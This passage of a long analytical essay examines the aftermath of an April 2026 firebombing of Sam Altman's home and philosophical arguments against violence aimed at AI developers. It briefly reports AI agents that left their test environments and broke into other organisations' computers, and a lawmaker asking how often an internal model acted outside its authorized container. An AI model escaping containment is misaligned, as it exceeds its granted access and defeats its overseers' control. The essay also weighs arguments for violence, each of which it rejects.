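Efforts to reform animal research from the inside continued during the attacks, however. From 1999 the government required every laboratory that used animals to have an ethical review process, and it set up a national center to find alternatives to animal experiments in 2004, when the campaign was near its height. The neuroscientist Colin Blakemore helped start a discussion group with opponents of animal research in the early 1990s, although activists had been targeting him for years. Laboratories also could not shut out government inspectors, who had a legal right to enter. AI evaluators mostly depend on a company's permission, so their access is easier to lose.

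The attackers had some local successes. Cambridge University dropped plans for a primate research center in 2004, partly because of the cost of security. But animal procedures in Britain rose from about 2.6 million in 2001 to 4.1 million in 2013, mostly because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice. Peaceful exposure could also get results from a secretive institution. After campaigners published an undercover investigation of Imperial College London in 2013, the college commissioned an independent review, which by the end of the year had called for substantial changes.

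### Whether the inside game is worth protecting

Some critics think safety advocates' work inside companies and governments mostly makes companies look responsible. If they are right, losing that work would add almost nothing to the harm an attack does.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers.

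The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a June letter about reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing center, had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI staff were informally reporting to a White House office by November, which raised doubts about the center's independence.

Critics distrust the petition too. Some say companies want regulation that would shut out competitors, or that talk of danger advertises their products. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that the other signatories he knows are sincere. That is believable, but sincere people can still lend credibility to a company that does not deserve it. Nate Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, complains instead that the wording plays down the chance that AI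 will destroy civilization.

The objection is strongest against voluntary testing, and Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything. But METR had secured the right to say when redactions affected its conclusions, so readers at least know how much they are missing. Without METR, they would have only Anthropic's word. Some other gains, such as California's whistleblower protections, are law and do not depend on a company's goodwill.

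If testers and safety researchers lend a company credibility it has not earned, they can withdraw it by resigning, refusing to sign its statements or publishing what they know. These are better options than violence, because an attack would make the company a victim and give it an excuse to remove its most troublesome critics while keeping the agreeable ones.

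## What followed the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

The firebombing of Altman's home is the first real test of predictions that opponents of violence made beforehand. Some thought a single violent act would probably brand the whole AI safety movement as extremist permanently.

| Prediction | What would confirm it | What had happened by December 2026 | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
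| People blame the whole movement | Lasting hostility to peaceful groups | Some blame in April, but prominent support for the movement's main warning by September | Advocates condemned the attack, and nobody was hurt |
| Public support falls | Lower support in polls after the attack than before | No clear evidence of a fall | Jobs and data centers have more influence on opinion |
| Companies become secretive | Tighter security and less outside testing | Tighter security, but wider access for one evaluator | Security was tightening in 2025 |
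| Companies monitor activists | New monitoring of peaceful critics | Anthropic advertised a job that includes tracking activism | Anthropic was already following protests |
| Governments treat critics as a threat | Terrorism charges and canceled meetings | Ordinary criminal charges, and some monitoring of critics | A wider crackdown on protest |
| Development speeds up | Companies cut caution and cite attacks | Rapid progress, but two chief executives called for a slowdown | Competition, and break-ins by AI agents |
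| More violence follows | More attacks with the same motive | Gunfire at the same house, and more threats | Anger about AI was already rising |

### How much one attack can reveal

Eight months is too short to confirm that anything is permanent, but long enough to make the strongest prediction, that a single attack would discredit the movement, less likely. Suppose someone initially gives that prediction a 50 percent chance of being true. They expect an 80 percent chance of clear signs within eight months if it is true, and a 10 percent chance of similar signs if it is false. When no clear signs appear, their estimate should fall to about 18 percent.

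The same months provide much less evidence about a milder prediction, such as a two-point loss of public support. If pollsters question 1,000 people before an attack and another 1,000 afterward, support has to change by about four points before they can be fairly sure the difference isn't chance, so a small loss could go unnoticed.

The attack also failed. A murder would have produced months of news coverage, and the public might have been much less forgiving. A trial could still bring the suspect's writings back into the news. With no comparison case, even a large change in opinion or policy might have had another cause.

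### Who took the blame

The essay *You can't trust violence* describes critics on Twitter immediately blaming the AI safety community for the attack, and calls this a double standard. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, spoke more generally, urging the nation to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Altman's response was fairly mild. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) reports that he linked the attack to public fear of the technology and called that fear justified. In a blog post that weekend, he wrote that people had to work within the democratic process even though it would be messy and slow. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* supports this appeal but calls it strange to ask everyone to calm down. Altman had once described the technology as possibly the greatest threat to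 humanity's continued existence, and people who believe that can be expected to panic, though not to become violent.

Other commentators blamed the industry. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reported the view that people can become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* was more critical of safety advocates, suggesting that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. It also noted that the warnings that seem to have influenced the attacker had once inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

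People did assign blame for the attack, but they spread it widely. Advocates helped their own position by condemning the violence. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, condemned the attack in a statement that Fortune (2026) covered within days.

By September the fear of extinction had become more respectable, at least among people who work on AI. More than a thousand of them had signed the July petition on pacing AI research. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The company's head of alignment science then agreed publicly that AI could kill humanity, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and stayed in the job. If the firebombing had made this belief disreputable inside Anthropic, a senior employee would have had good reason to keep quiet.

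Insiders had known about the danger for years, so one attack was unlikely to change their view of it. Someone who first heard of AI safety through the firebombing might still associate the two. The prediction that one attack would make the whole movement look violent has held up poorly among insiders, and nobody has tested it properly among the general public.

### Public opinion

Americans already disliked much about AI before the attack. In a January poll by Marquette Law School, which Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026) cites, 62 percent said that the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. Stanford University's annual AI Index came out three days after the firebombing but used older surveys. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* points to its finding that 73 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive long-term effect on jobs, compared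 with 23 percent of the public.

In September, Krištopaitytė reported that 52 percent of Americans were worried about AI. That figure cannot show how the attack affected safety advocates, because people can worry about AI and also distrust the groups that warn about it. It would have been more useful to ask Americans about those groups, or about an AI treaty, in both March and May.

Reactions on social media suggest that the attack did not simply disgust people, though they are a poor measure of public opinion. The Week's *AI: The backlash turns violent* quotes a CNN report that many users justified the attack, and adds that some activists called the suspect a hero. Transformer observed that members of the public with no ties to AI safety celebrated the attack, while people in the field condemned it.

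The people who post about an attack are not a representative sample of the public, because someone who is appalled may post nothing. But if Transformer is right about the split, the split made it easier for safety advocates to distance themselves from the attacker. It is also a reason for them to worry, because they can discourage violence among their own supporters but have little influence over a stranger who is angry about losing a job.

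### Security and openness at the companies

OpenAI had already locked down its San Francisco offices in 2025, after an activist allegedly threatened the company. The company told staff to remove their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Similar precautions in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the firebombing changed OpenAI's security practices.

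The attack surely made companies take later threats more seriously. Five days afterward, a man got into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with a top executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The forum thread *Public AI Blow Back* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the incident, which ended without violence or an arrest.

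Opponents of violence were more worried that companies would use security as an excuse to hide their work. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's published assessment, but it cited competition rather than security. It had also recently widened METR's access, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to use the attack as an excuse to shut out testers.

### Whether Anthropic is tracking activists

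In September 2026 Krištopaitytė reported that Anthropic was building a surveillance system to monitor anti-AI activists. The day before, *The American Prospect* had published an investigation by Daniel Boguslaw that relied on a job advertisement, a podcast and Anthropic's statements to other journalists.

The August advertisement was for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats". Its list of threats included terrorism, crime, activism and attacks by foreign states. Putting activism on the same list as terrorism is troubling, because most activism is lawful. But the advertisement does not say which activists the specialist would track, or how.

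In the 2025 podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations center, described an executive's trip to a large city the year before. Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks, warned that a planned protest would start earlier than announced. Anthropic's staff had an hour's notice and took the executive to the hotel by another route and in through a service entrance. Another security manager on the podcast said the aim was to move from reacting to threats toward predicting and preventing them.

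Anthropic also reports people to the police. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a user told Claude he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police but refused to give them the messages, citing its own policy, so officers could not judge for themselves how serious the threat was. The police made no arrest, and the man later said he had been joking. Eric Goldman, a law professor, pointed out that a company could face heavy liability if it stays silent and a crime follows. He also expects AI companies to report more harmless people as public hatred of the companies grows.

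Anthropic did not reply to Boguslaw. In a July statement to the *Wall Street Journal*, it had described a "person-of-interest process" for following worrying conduct, which it said helps it notice escalation early. Ulaş (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, a Turkish account of the investigation, says the company rejects the allegations.

Anthropic follows protests that might affect its executives, keeps files on people whose behavior alarms it, and wanted to hire someone whose duties would cover activism. This evidence supports less than the headlines claimed, and does not prove that the company keeps files on peaceful critics in general. The protest monitoring and the rifle case came before the firebombing, so the attack did not start the practice. It may have helped expand it, since the job advertisement came four months later, but threats against AI companies were rising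 throughout the year and could also explain the expansion.

People who fear AI still have some reason to be uneasy about this. Monitoring that starts in response to a rifle can expand to cover protests, and each further attack would make it harder for critics to object.

### What governments did

The authorities treated the firebombing as an ordinary crime, at least at first, and did not charge the suspect with terrorism. There is no sign that the attack is why police monitored posts opposing data centers.

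Boguslaw reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. Boguslaw worries that officials could then label people who oppose AI companies as extremists. Opponents of violence predicted something close to this, but Boguslaw's worry is about what might follow from a designation that the group had only proposed.

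After the attack, some lawmakers demanded more openness from AI companies. On September 2, Representative Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not released its logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models or fully answered most of his questions. Casar (2026) had asked, for example, how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorized container, the restricted computing environment meant to confine it.

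Politicians did not shun the safety movement in the November elections either. Transformer's analysis that month, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that pro-safety campaign groups did well while the AI industry's groups did poorly. Democrats won by wide margins across the country, and AI seems to have decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, so voters' fear of AI does not explain all of this. But a movement the public regarded as a terrorist threat would have been a poor ally for any candidate.

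### Why the calls for a slowdown probably had another cause

On September 12, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman had joined those urging caution, amid fears that companies were building powerful AI faster than they could make it safe. OpenAI also planned to delay going public. Someone who favors violence might claim this as a success, since Altman had been targeted with a firebomb five months earlier.

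Break-ins by AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) are a more likely cause of the calls for a slowdown. In July, the industry learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, and later that month Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. The calls came within two months of these disclosures.

The break-ins were also evidence for the executives' claim. When an AI agent leaves its test environment and enters a stranger's computers, people have a direct reason to doubt that developers can control their systems, whereas a firebomb shows only that somebody is angry or frightened. Casar's letters were about such break-ins, which the state legislators also cited in their September statement.

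The break-ins cannot explain everything, however. On June 5, weeks before the first disclosures, ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026) described Anthropic as calling for a global freeze on development. That was eight weeks after the firebombing, so the timing alone cannot rule out some influence from the attack. But the warning was about losing control of AI, a danger Anthropic had discussed for years. Anthropic may also have known in June about progress that alarmed outsiders only later, since Axios notes that the leading companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early results from future models months ahead.

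Coxon's resignation added to the pressure. Nolan (2026) reported it in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* on September 9, three days before NPR's story. According to Axios, it marked a change in the argument over AI, which until then had mostly been about jobs, deepfakes, electricity bills and data centers.

These events are weak evidence against the prediction that attacks would make companies race. The best models kept improving, and a new one set a record in November. Companies had many commercial reasons to hurry, and the executives who called for a slowdown wanted rivals to slow down too. If the attack made anyone at these companies work faster, the effect was too small to distinguish from the effects of everything else that happened in 2026.

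### Whether more violence followed

Two days after the firebombing, two people in their twenties allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car. Fortune reported that it was unclear whether they were targeting Altman. If they were, the first attack may have inspired them or drawn attention to the house.

Violence connected with AI had begun before the firebombing. The week before, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a new data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". A security firm reported a sevenfold rise in online threats, but it measured the rise from late February, so part of it may have come before the attack.

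Most people who act against AI choose very different methods from the attacker's. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined 931,640 posts made in 25 Reddit communities through mid-June and identified 3,312 anti-AI actions that users discussed or reported taking. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, 55.8 percent of the actions targeted the collection of online material or the data companies use for training. People who posted about these actions were less likely than others in the same community to write toxic posts.

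This is mildly reassuring, but moderators delete threats, and someone planning a murder has good reason not to announce it on Reddit. Two or three violent people can also do serious harm even if thousands of others stay peaceful.

### What lawful opponents achieved

Lawful opponents of data centers had far more visible results than the firebomber. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) cites a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, of 20 projects worth $98 billion that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. The opponents used ordinary local politics roughly a year before anyone threw a firebomb at Altman's gate, so they did not need a violent fringe to make officials listen.

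The total overstates how much they slowed AI, because it combines canceled projects with delayed ones, and a company that loses one site can often build at another. But no one has shown that the firebombing stopped or delayed any project.

Lawful opponents can also replace the officials who make these decisions. Fortune reports that voters removed local officials who had approved a data center, and their successors can vote on later proposals. But most of these campaigners worry about electricity bills, water and their neighborhoods. Their success is good evidence that peaceful opposition can stop a data center from being built, but much weaker evidence that it can win an international treaty on superintelligence.

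## Moral rules against violence, even for a good end

After the firebombing of Altman's home, many people who fear extinction from AI repeated that violence would not work. Critics objected that if an attack is wrong only because it would fail, then a successful attack would be right.

### Would it be right if it worked?

thezvi calls this perhaps the worst argument of all. Some critics used it even against people who had called violence both immoral and ineffective, because those people had not added that they would still condemn it if it worked. thezvi likens this to asking a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and getting angry at having to ask. People discuss effectiveness, in thezvi's view, because it is the less obvious part of the case, while nearly everyone already agrees that such violence is immoral. thezvi also answers the question directly and says that violence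 would be immoral even if it were effective.

Yudkowsky referred critics to a 2008 essay where he explained his moral view. Other AI safety advocates said that trying to murder Altman is evil.

The complaint is partly justified, because people who give only one reason for not doing something usually give the most important one. If a man says he won't rob his neighbor because the neighbor has an alarm, we worry that he would rob someone without one. But people who argue that violence would be ineffective are often answering someone who assumes it would help, so they naturally dispute that assumption. They may also have another reason to reject violence that would be enough by itself.

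The claim that violence would be wrong even if it worked needs an argument. Philosophers have offered several, and some of their theories allow exceptions.

### The claims of the person attacked

Suppose a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs could save them. If nothing else is at stake, a strict consequentialist has to say the surgeon should kill the healthy patient. Almost everyone finds this appalling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), deontologists can explain why, because they hold that some choices are wrong however good their results.

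Immanuel Kant, the philosopher most closely associated with deontology, held that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends. The surgeon treats the healthy patient merely as a supply of organs. The five patients' need gives them no right to another person's body, and the healthy patient's claim to stay alive does not weaken as more people need organs.

According to Rawling's *Deontology*, some deontologists hold that you may not intentionally kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to stop other people from intentionally killing many more. A consequentialist would try to minimize the number of such killings, even if that meant committing one.

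Kant's ban on using people fits some attacks better than others. The surgeon needs the healthy patient's body, but someone who kills an AI executive to stop their work would be equally satisfied if the executive had never existed. On a narrow reading, that attacker is removing an obstacle rather than using a person. An attacker who wants to frighten other executives or inspire imitators does use the victim, because the killing is meant to send a message. The ban on intentionally killing innocent people covers both cases if the executive counts as innocent, which depends on the ethics of self-defence, but a security guard or a child asleep in the house is innocent on any view.

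Kant also said that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Suppose an attacker's principle is to kill anyone whose work seems likely to cause a catastrophe. Some accelerationists think AI will cure diseases and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer, and thezvi reports that some have called for violence on that basis. The attacker could hardly want them to follow the same principle.

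The main objection to deontology is that it seems to put avoiding wrongdoing oneself above what happens to everyone else. If killing is so terrible, why not kill one person to prevent five killings? Some deontologists reply that each wrong is done to a particular person, and that nobody suffers the sum of five separate wrongs. Taken strictly, this would imply that five deaths are no worse than one, which few of them accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of numbers "a huge thorn in the deontologist's side".

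An attacker could also argue that doing nothing lets everyone die. Many deontologists distinguish between killing and failing to save, as most of us do between drowning a baby and failing to pull one out of a puddle. Both are terrible, and some philosophers think they are equally bad. But even those philosophers would have to show that an attack would save someone before they could liken not attacking to leaving the baby in the puddle.

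### When everyone's life is at stake

Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction may take "the world perish" literally, and many people would find it fanatical to let everyone die rather than break a moral rule.

*Threshold deontologists* avoid this conclusion by holding that moral rules give way when the consequences of following them are bad enough. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) write in *Deontological ethics* that some deontologists think a rule may yield "if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe". On one such view, it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do so to save a thousand. In another version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it would take less to justify damaging equipment than to justify killing.

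Critics ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not 900. They also point out the strange result that if the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it might be permissible to pull in one more so that killing an innocent person to save them all becomes allowed. Human extinction avoids this difficulty because it would kill more than eight billion people, which would surely pass any threshold.

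A threshold deontologist need not accept an attack on an AI developer. In the torture example, the torture is certain to save the thousand people, but an attacker can't be sure that the attack would prevent a disaster. The size of a disaster is a reason to break a moral rule only if breaking it would help prevent the disaster.

One way to allow for uncertainty is to multiply the lives at stake by the chance of saving them. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth 8,000 lives on average, which is above a threshold of a thousand. Anyone who thought killing gave them such a chance would then be allowed to kill. Some people would use this to justify killing virologists or heads of state, and people who think only AI can save humanity would use it against AI safety researchers. The rule against killing would protect almost nobody. The Stanford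 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses the wider problem that tiny chances of enormous gains or losses dominate every decision.

A threshold deontologist who wants the rule to keep its force therefore has good reason to permit violence only if it would probably avert the disaster and nothing less harmful would do so. An attack on an AI developer fails both tests. It would probably delay AI by weeks or months at most, and the delay would save people only if governments or researchers used it well. If an attack lowered the chance of extinction from 90 percent to 89, it would prevent extinction only one time in a hundred.

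Someone could object that one percent of eight billion lives is 80 million, and that "probably" is as arbitrary as a threshold of a thousand. The objection is serious because no theory specifies exactly how likely success has to be. But a person who drops the requirement that success be probable still has to show that the attack would lower the risk of extinction at all. If its other effects raise the risk by more than the delay lowers it (*c* is greater than *b*), the attack fails even this weaker test. The moral argument then depends on the practical one, as the critics complained.

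### Choosing rules by their results

*Rule consequentialists* also forbid murder for a good end, but they justify the rule by its results. In the philosopher Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the best code of rules. The best code is the one that would be expected to do the most for people's well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it.

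The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) notes that consequentialists, even those who think only results make an act right or wrong, almost never recommend calculating the best act each time as a general way to make decisions. People often don't know what their acts will lead to, and finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially when they are hurried or biased. And they might stop trusting one another if they knew that anyone would lie, steal or attack whenever doing so seemed likely to bring the best results, although philosophers disagree about whether trust would break down.

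The best moral code also has to be simple enough to teach. Each exception makes the rules harder to learn and gives people another excuse to break them. If parents taught every child not to kill *unless convinced that it would prevent a catastrophe*, some would grow up convinced that a vaccine researcher, a judge or an AI executive was about to cause one.

Hooker does include one broad exception, a rule to prevent disasters even if that means breaking other rules. How bad the disaster must be depends on the rule being broken. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, points out that we may break a promise to save a life, but may not cut off one person's legs to save another's life.

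Woollard also discusses how many people must be under threat before it is right to break a moral rule to save them. In one example, a demon will torture eight million people in London for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie, and he should still lie if the demon threatens one person fewer, and so on as the number shrinks. Woollard thinks that saving even one person from a year of torture would justify an ordinary lie. For a more serious wrong, such as cutting off Harriet's finger, the best code probably has no exact number, because people would struggle to learn a rule that treated two nearly identical cases as completely different.

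Extinction is so far past any such line that the vagueness hardly matters. The disaster rule may even require more of people when humanity's survival is at stake. Hooker limits how much people must sacrifice to help strangers, partly because teaching everyone to make large sacrifices would take great effort. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that this limit does not apply to reducing the risk of extinction. If so, people might have to give much more of their own money and time to reduce that risk, but this duty would not give them a right to sacrifice anyone else.

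The disaster rule also does not justify an attack that would probably fail to prevent the disaster. Rule consequentialists choose rules using justified estimates of probability, including estimates of how often people would misuse the exception. If a private conviction were enough to permit killing, many people would probably die for each disaster averted. The best code would more likely require strong evidence that other people could check.

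Deontologists object that rule consequentialism gives the wrong reason for condemning murder. If an attacker killed Altman's security guard, a rule consequentialist could say that the attacker broke a rule that has good results when people generally follow it. A deontologist would say that the attacker wronged the guard, who had a right not to be killed. The deontologist's answer seems closer to what most people mean when they call murder wrong.

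### A fixed rule for unreliable minds

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, gives a different reason for following a fixed rule. He argues that humans run on "corrupted hardware" because they evolved to seize power while sincerely believing they were doing it for the good of the tribe. Once in power, they tended to benefit themselves. So someone's sense that taking power is righteous is weak evidence that it would help anyone else.

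Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule such as "do not murder, even for the good of the tribe". The rule may look absurd, because it forbids murder even when murder would help. He considered changing the wording to "even when it *seems* to help", but he expected people to reply that in their case it really would, because a biased conclusion looks like a fact to the person who holds it.

Yudkowsky also considers a version of the surgeon's dilemma in which you can stop a train from killing five people only by pushing one person in front of it. He imagines replying that no human could be in this situation, because a human cannot be certain that the push will work and that nothing else would. He then admits that this seems like a dodge, because life does force such choices on people. For example, legal systems cannot catch the guilty without sometimes jailing the innocent.

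The essay partly supports the critics who asked whether violence would be right if it worked. Yudkowsky does not think rules against killing are right in themselves. He says an artificial mind without the human weakness for power might be right to kill one person to save five, and he describes his position as "all still ultimately consequentialism". But he thinks humans should not trust themselves to recognize such a case. He can therefore reject violence by humans even when it seems likely to work, without claiming that killing would be wrong for every possible mind.

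Yudkowsky's rule resembles the lesson of the unilateralist's curse, but the curse can arise even when people's errors are unbiased, whereas he describes errors that consistently favor the person making them. His evolutionary explanation is plausible, but the essay gives no data on how large the bias is. The explanation also applies less well to an attacker who expects to go to prison than to a politician who seizes power, though an attacker can still gain from believing that violence would help, for example by feeling like a hero or having an excuse for anger.

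### Someone who is 95 percent sure

Suppose a woman is 95 percent sure that attacking an AI company would reduce the risk of extinction. For simplicity, we count the benefit as +1 if she is right and the harm as −1 if she is wrong, and leave out the harm to the victims. By her estimate, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.05, or +0.90, so the attack looks clearly worthwhile.

Now suppose that 100 people before her were equally sure that violence would serve a good cause, and only 20 of them were right. If she is no better a judge than they were, her chance of being right is 20 percent, and the expected result is 0.20 − 0.80, or −0.60. The result has changed only because she has learned that people as certain as she is are usually wrong.

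She might reply that she has thought harder than the others and compromise between her own estimate and their record.

| Weight she gives her own estimate | Chance that the attack helps | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | +0.90 |
| 50% | 57.5% | +0.15 |
| 20% | 35% | −0.30 |
| 0% | 20% | −0.60 |

If she gives her own estimate more than 40 percent of the weight, the attack still looks worthwhile. But the 100 people before her could also have thought they were exceptions, and the bias that made her too confident about the attack may also make her give her own judgment too much weight. A fixed rule can therefore work better than telling people to be more modest. If all 100 had followed a rule against violence, they would have missed 20 beneficial acts and avoided 80 harmful ones.

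The 20 percent figure is invented, because nobody has kept such a record. The nearest evidence, which is indirect, is that the activists Feinberg and colleagues surveyed seem to have misjudged how the public reacts to extreme tactics. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues more generally that a rational person allows for the possibility that experts are wrong, even when they state exact probabilities. Someone planning an attack alone, with nobody to check their reasoning, has more reason to allow for error.

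The sums also depend on the assumption that a success does as much good as a failure does harm. If each success did more than four times as much good as each failure did harm, the 20 successes would outweigh the 80 failures. Someone who thinks an attack might save humanity could therefore argue that a poor record does not matter. But a failed attack could also lead to human extinction, for example by preventing a treaty, so the possible good and the possible harm are both enormous.

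### Rules that protect injustice

Fixed rules have also helped keep unjust systems in place. People who condemn all private violence have to explain what enslaved people should have done under laws that treated them as property. One reader of thezvi's post objected that rebelling against a corrupt state requires violence. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asked what people should do if legal authorities refuse to act, and whether any moral principle makes non-state violence always wrong.

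*We Should Talk About The Morality of Political Violence*, an essay about American politics, asks for moral rather than practical arguments against violence. It argues that Americans usually have good reasons to reject violence because everyone has a political voice and courts place some limits on the powerful. Those reasons weaken when leaders deny their opponents a voice and ignore the courts. The essay accepts one moral argument that is partly practical, that violence can bring retaliation against innocent people who never chose to take part.

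The essay argues that the case for violence is strongest when the targets are armed government agents who are using unlawful force against people who are not fighting. An executive at home in bed is not a government agent and is not using force against anyone. People who oppose AI companies can still vote, sue and publish, and by 2026 they had helped pass laws and block data centers. They may reasonably fear that a treaty will come too late, but they have lawful ways to seek one.

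A rule consequentialist can also reject the rules a society already has. Hooker's theory ignores the cost of persuading people to give up a sexist or racist code, so that an unjust rule gains no protection from being familiar. Yudkowsky's essay is more open to the criticism that it favors existing rules, because he says he tries to follow the prohibitions people have made "to live in peace with one another". One commenter doubted that the limits a fallible mind needs would match existing laws and customs so closely. They need not match everywhere, and the rule against murder has a much better claim to be one of those limits than many other customs do.

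### How firm each prohibition is

The other main criticism is that a ban that depends on consequences is not absolute. This is true of rule consequentialism and Yudkowsky's argument, and threshold deontologists allow exceptions too.

| View | When killing an innocent person for a good end could be right | Verdict on attacking AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute deontology | Never | Wrong, even if it would prevent extinction |
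| Threshold deontology | When it would avert a vast disaster | Wrong unless it would probably prevent extinction and nothing milder would |
| Rule consequentialism | When the best code's disaster rule allows it | Almost certainly wrong without strong evidence that it would prevent extinction |
| Yudkowsky's rule | When a mind without human biases judges it best | Wrong for a human, however confident |
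| Case-by-case consequentialism | Whenever it has the best results | Wrong if another choice would do more good |

The table treats AI staff as innocent. Sabotage that endangers nobody breaks a weaker rule than murder does, so threshold deontologists and rule consequentialists would allow it in a less extreme emergency. It would still have to help prevent the disaster, and a cyberattack that delays one company by a week probably would not.

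thezvi's claim that political violence is never acceptable, with no exceptions, needs something close to the absolute view. People who hold one of the other views can still condemn the April attack without reservation. But if a critic describes an imaginary case in which killing one innocent person is certain to save humanity and nothing else could, most of them should admit that the killing might be right. Nobody deciding whether to attack an AI company knows any such thing.

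## Defence of others and the difference between law and private force

Most people who condemn murder accept that a bystander may use force to save others from a killer. Someone who thinks AI developers are endangering everyone's life can appeal to the same principle. This is probably the best moral case for attacking them, because it treats the developers as aggressors rather than as innocent people sacrificed for a good end.

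The philosopher Jason Brennan gives an example with similar stakes in *When May We Kill Government Agents?* Ann, a janitor, is cleaning the White House Situation Room when she hears the president decide to launch nuclear weapons at Russia. A general has already entered one launch code. Ann tries to restrain the president, who breaks free, and she shoots him before he can enter his own code. Brennan expects most people to approve of shooting a terrorist in that position, and sees no reason to judge the president differently.

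Defence of others does not justify violence against AI executives, even though they are arguably gambling with everyone's lives. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A bystander may use force against a man who points a revolver at a stranger, even if only one of its six chambers is loaded, because the danger is immediate and force can stop it. Attacking an executive would not stop AI development, because the company and its competitors could continue, whereas an enforced law could restrain them all.

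Defensive force is normally justified only if the threat is real and imminent and the target is liable, meaning that the force would not wrong them. The force must also be necessary and proportionate, with a reasonable prospect of success.

### A real and imminent threat

In Brennan's summary of the common law, a person may kill in self-defense if they are not the aggressor, believe they are in imminent danger of severe injury, and reasonably believe that killing is necessary to avoid it. Nearly the same rules apply to defending a stranger. Human rights law is similar. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that, outside armed conflict, lethal force is typically lawful only against an imminent threat to life.

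People who fear superintelligence can object that nobody could stop it once it existed, so waiting until the threat is imminent would be fatal. Some philosophers think imminence matters mainly as a sign that force is necessary. A hostage who learns on Monday that her kidnappers will kill her on Friday may fight on Tuesday if that is her last chance.

Even on this looser reading, the attack on Altman's home was not anyone's last chance to prevent the harm. Whether OpenAI would build a superintelligence still depended on later work by many people and on decisions by governments and the company, whereas in Ann's case the president only had to enter a code. But the condition could be met in future if a developer were about to start a system that was very likely to kill people, so this objection to violence may weaken as AI advances.

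It is also unclear how probable a threat must be to justify defensive force. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that such force always comes before the harm it is meant to prevent, yet almost none of the literature discusses how sure the defender must be. One chance in six, as when someone fires a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded, seems enough, and one in a billion does not. The revolver's odds are known, but experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously.

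### Whether AI developers are liable

Even if the danger is real, philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable to defensive force. Some require the person to be blameworthy. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), would even allow a man trapped in a well to kill someone the wind has blown in, if the falling person would otherwise crush him.

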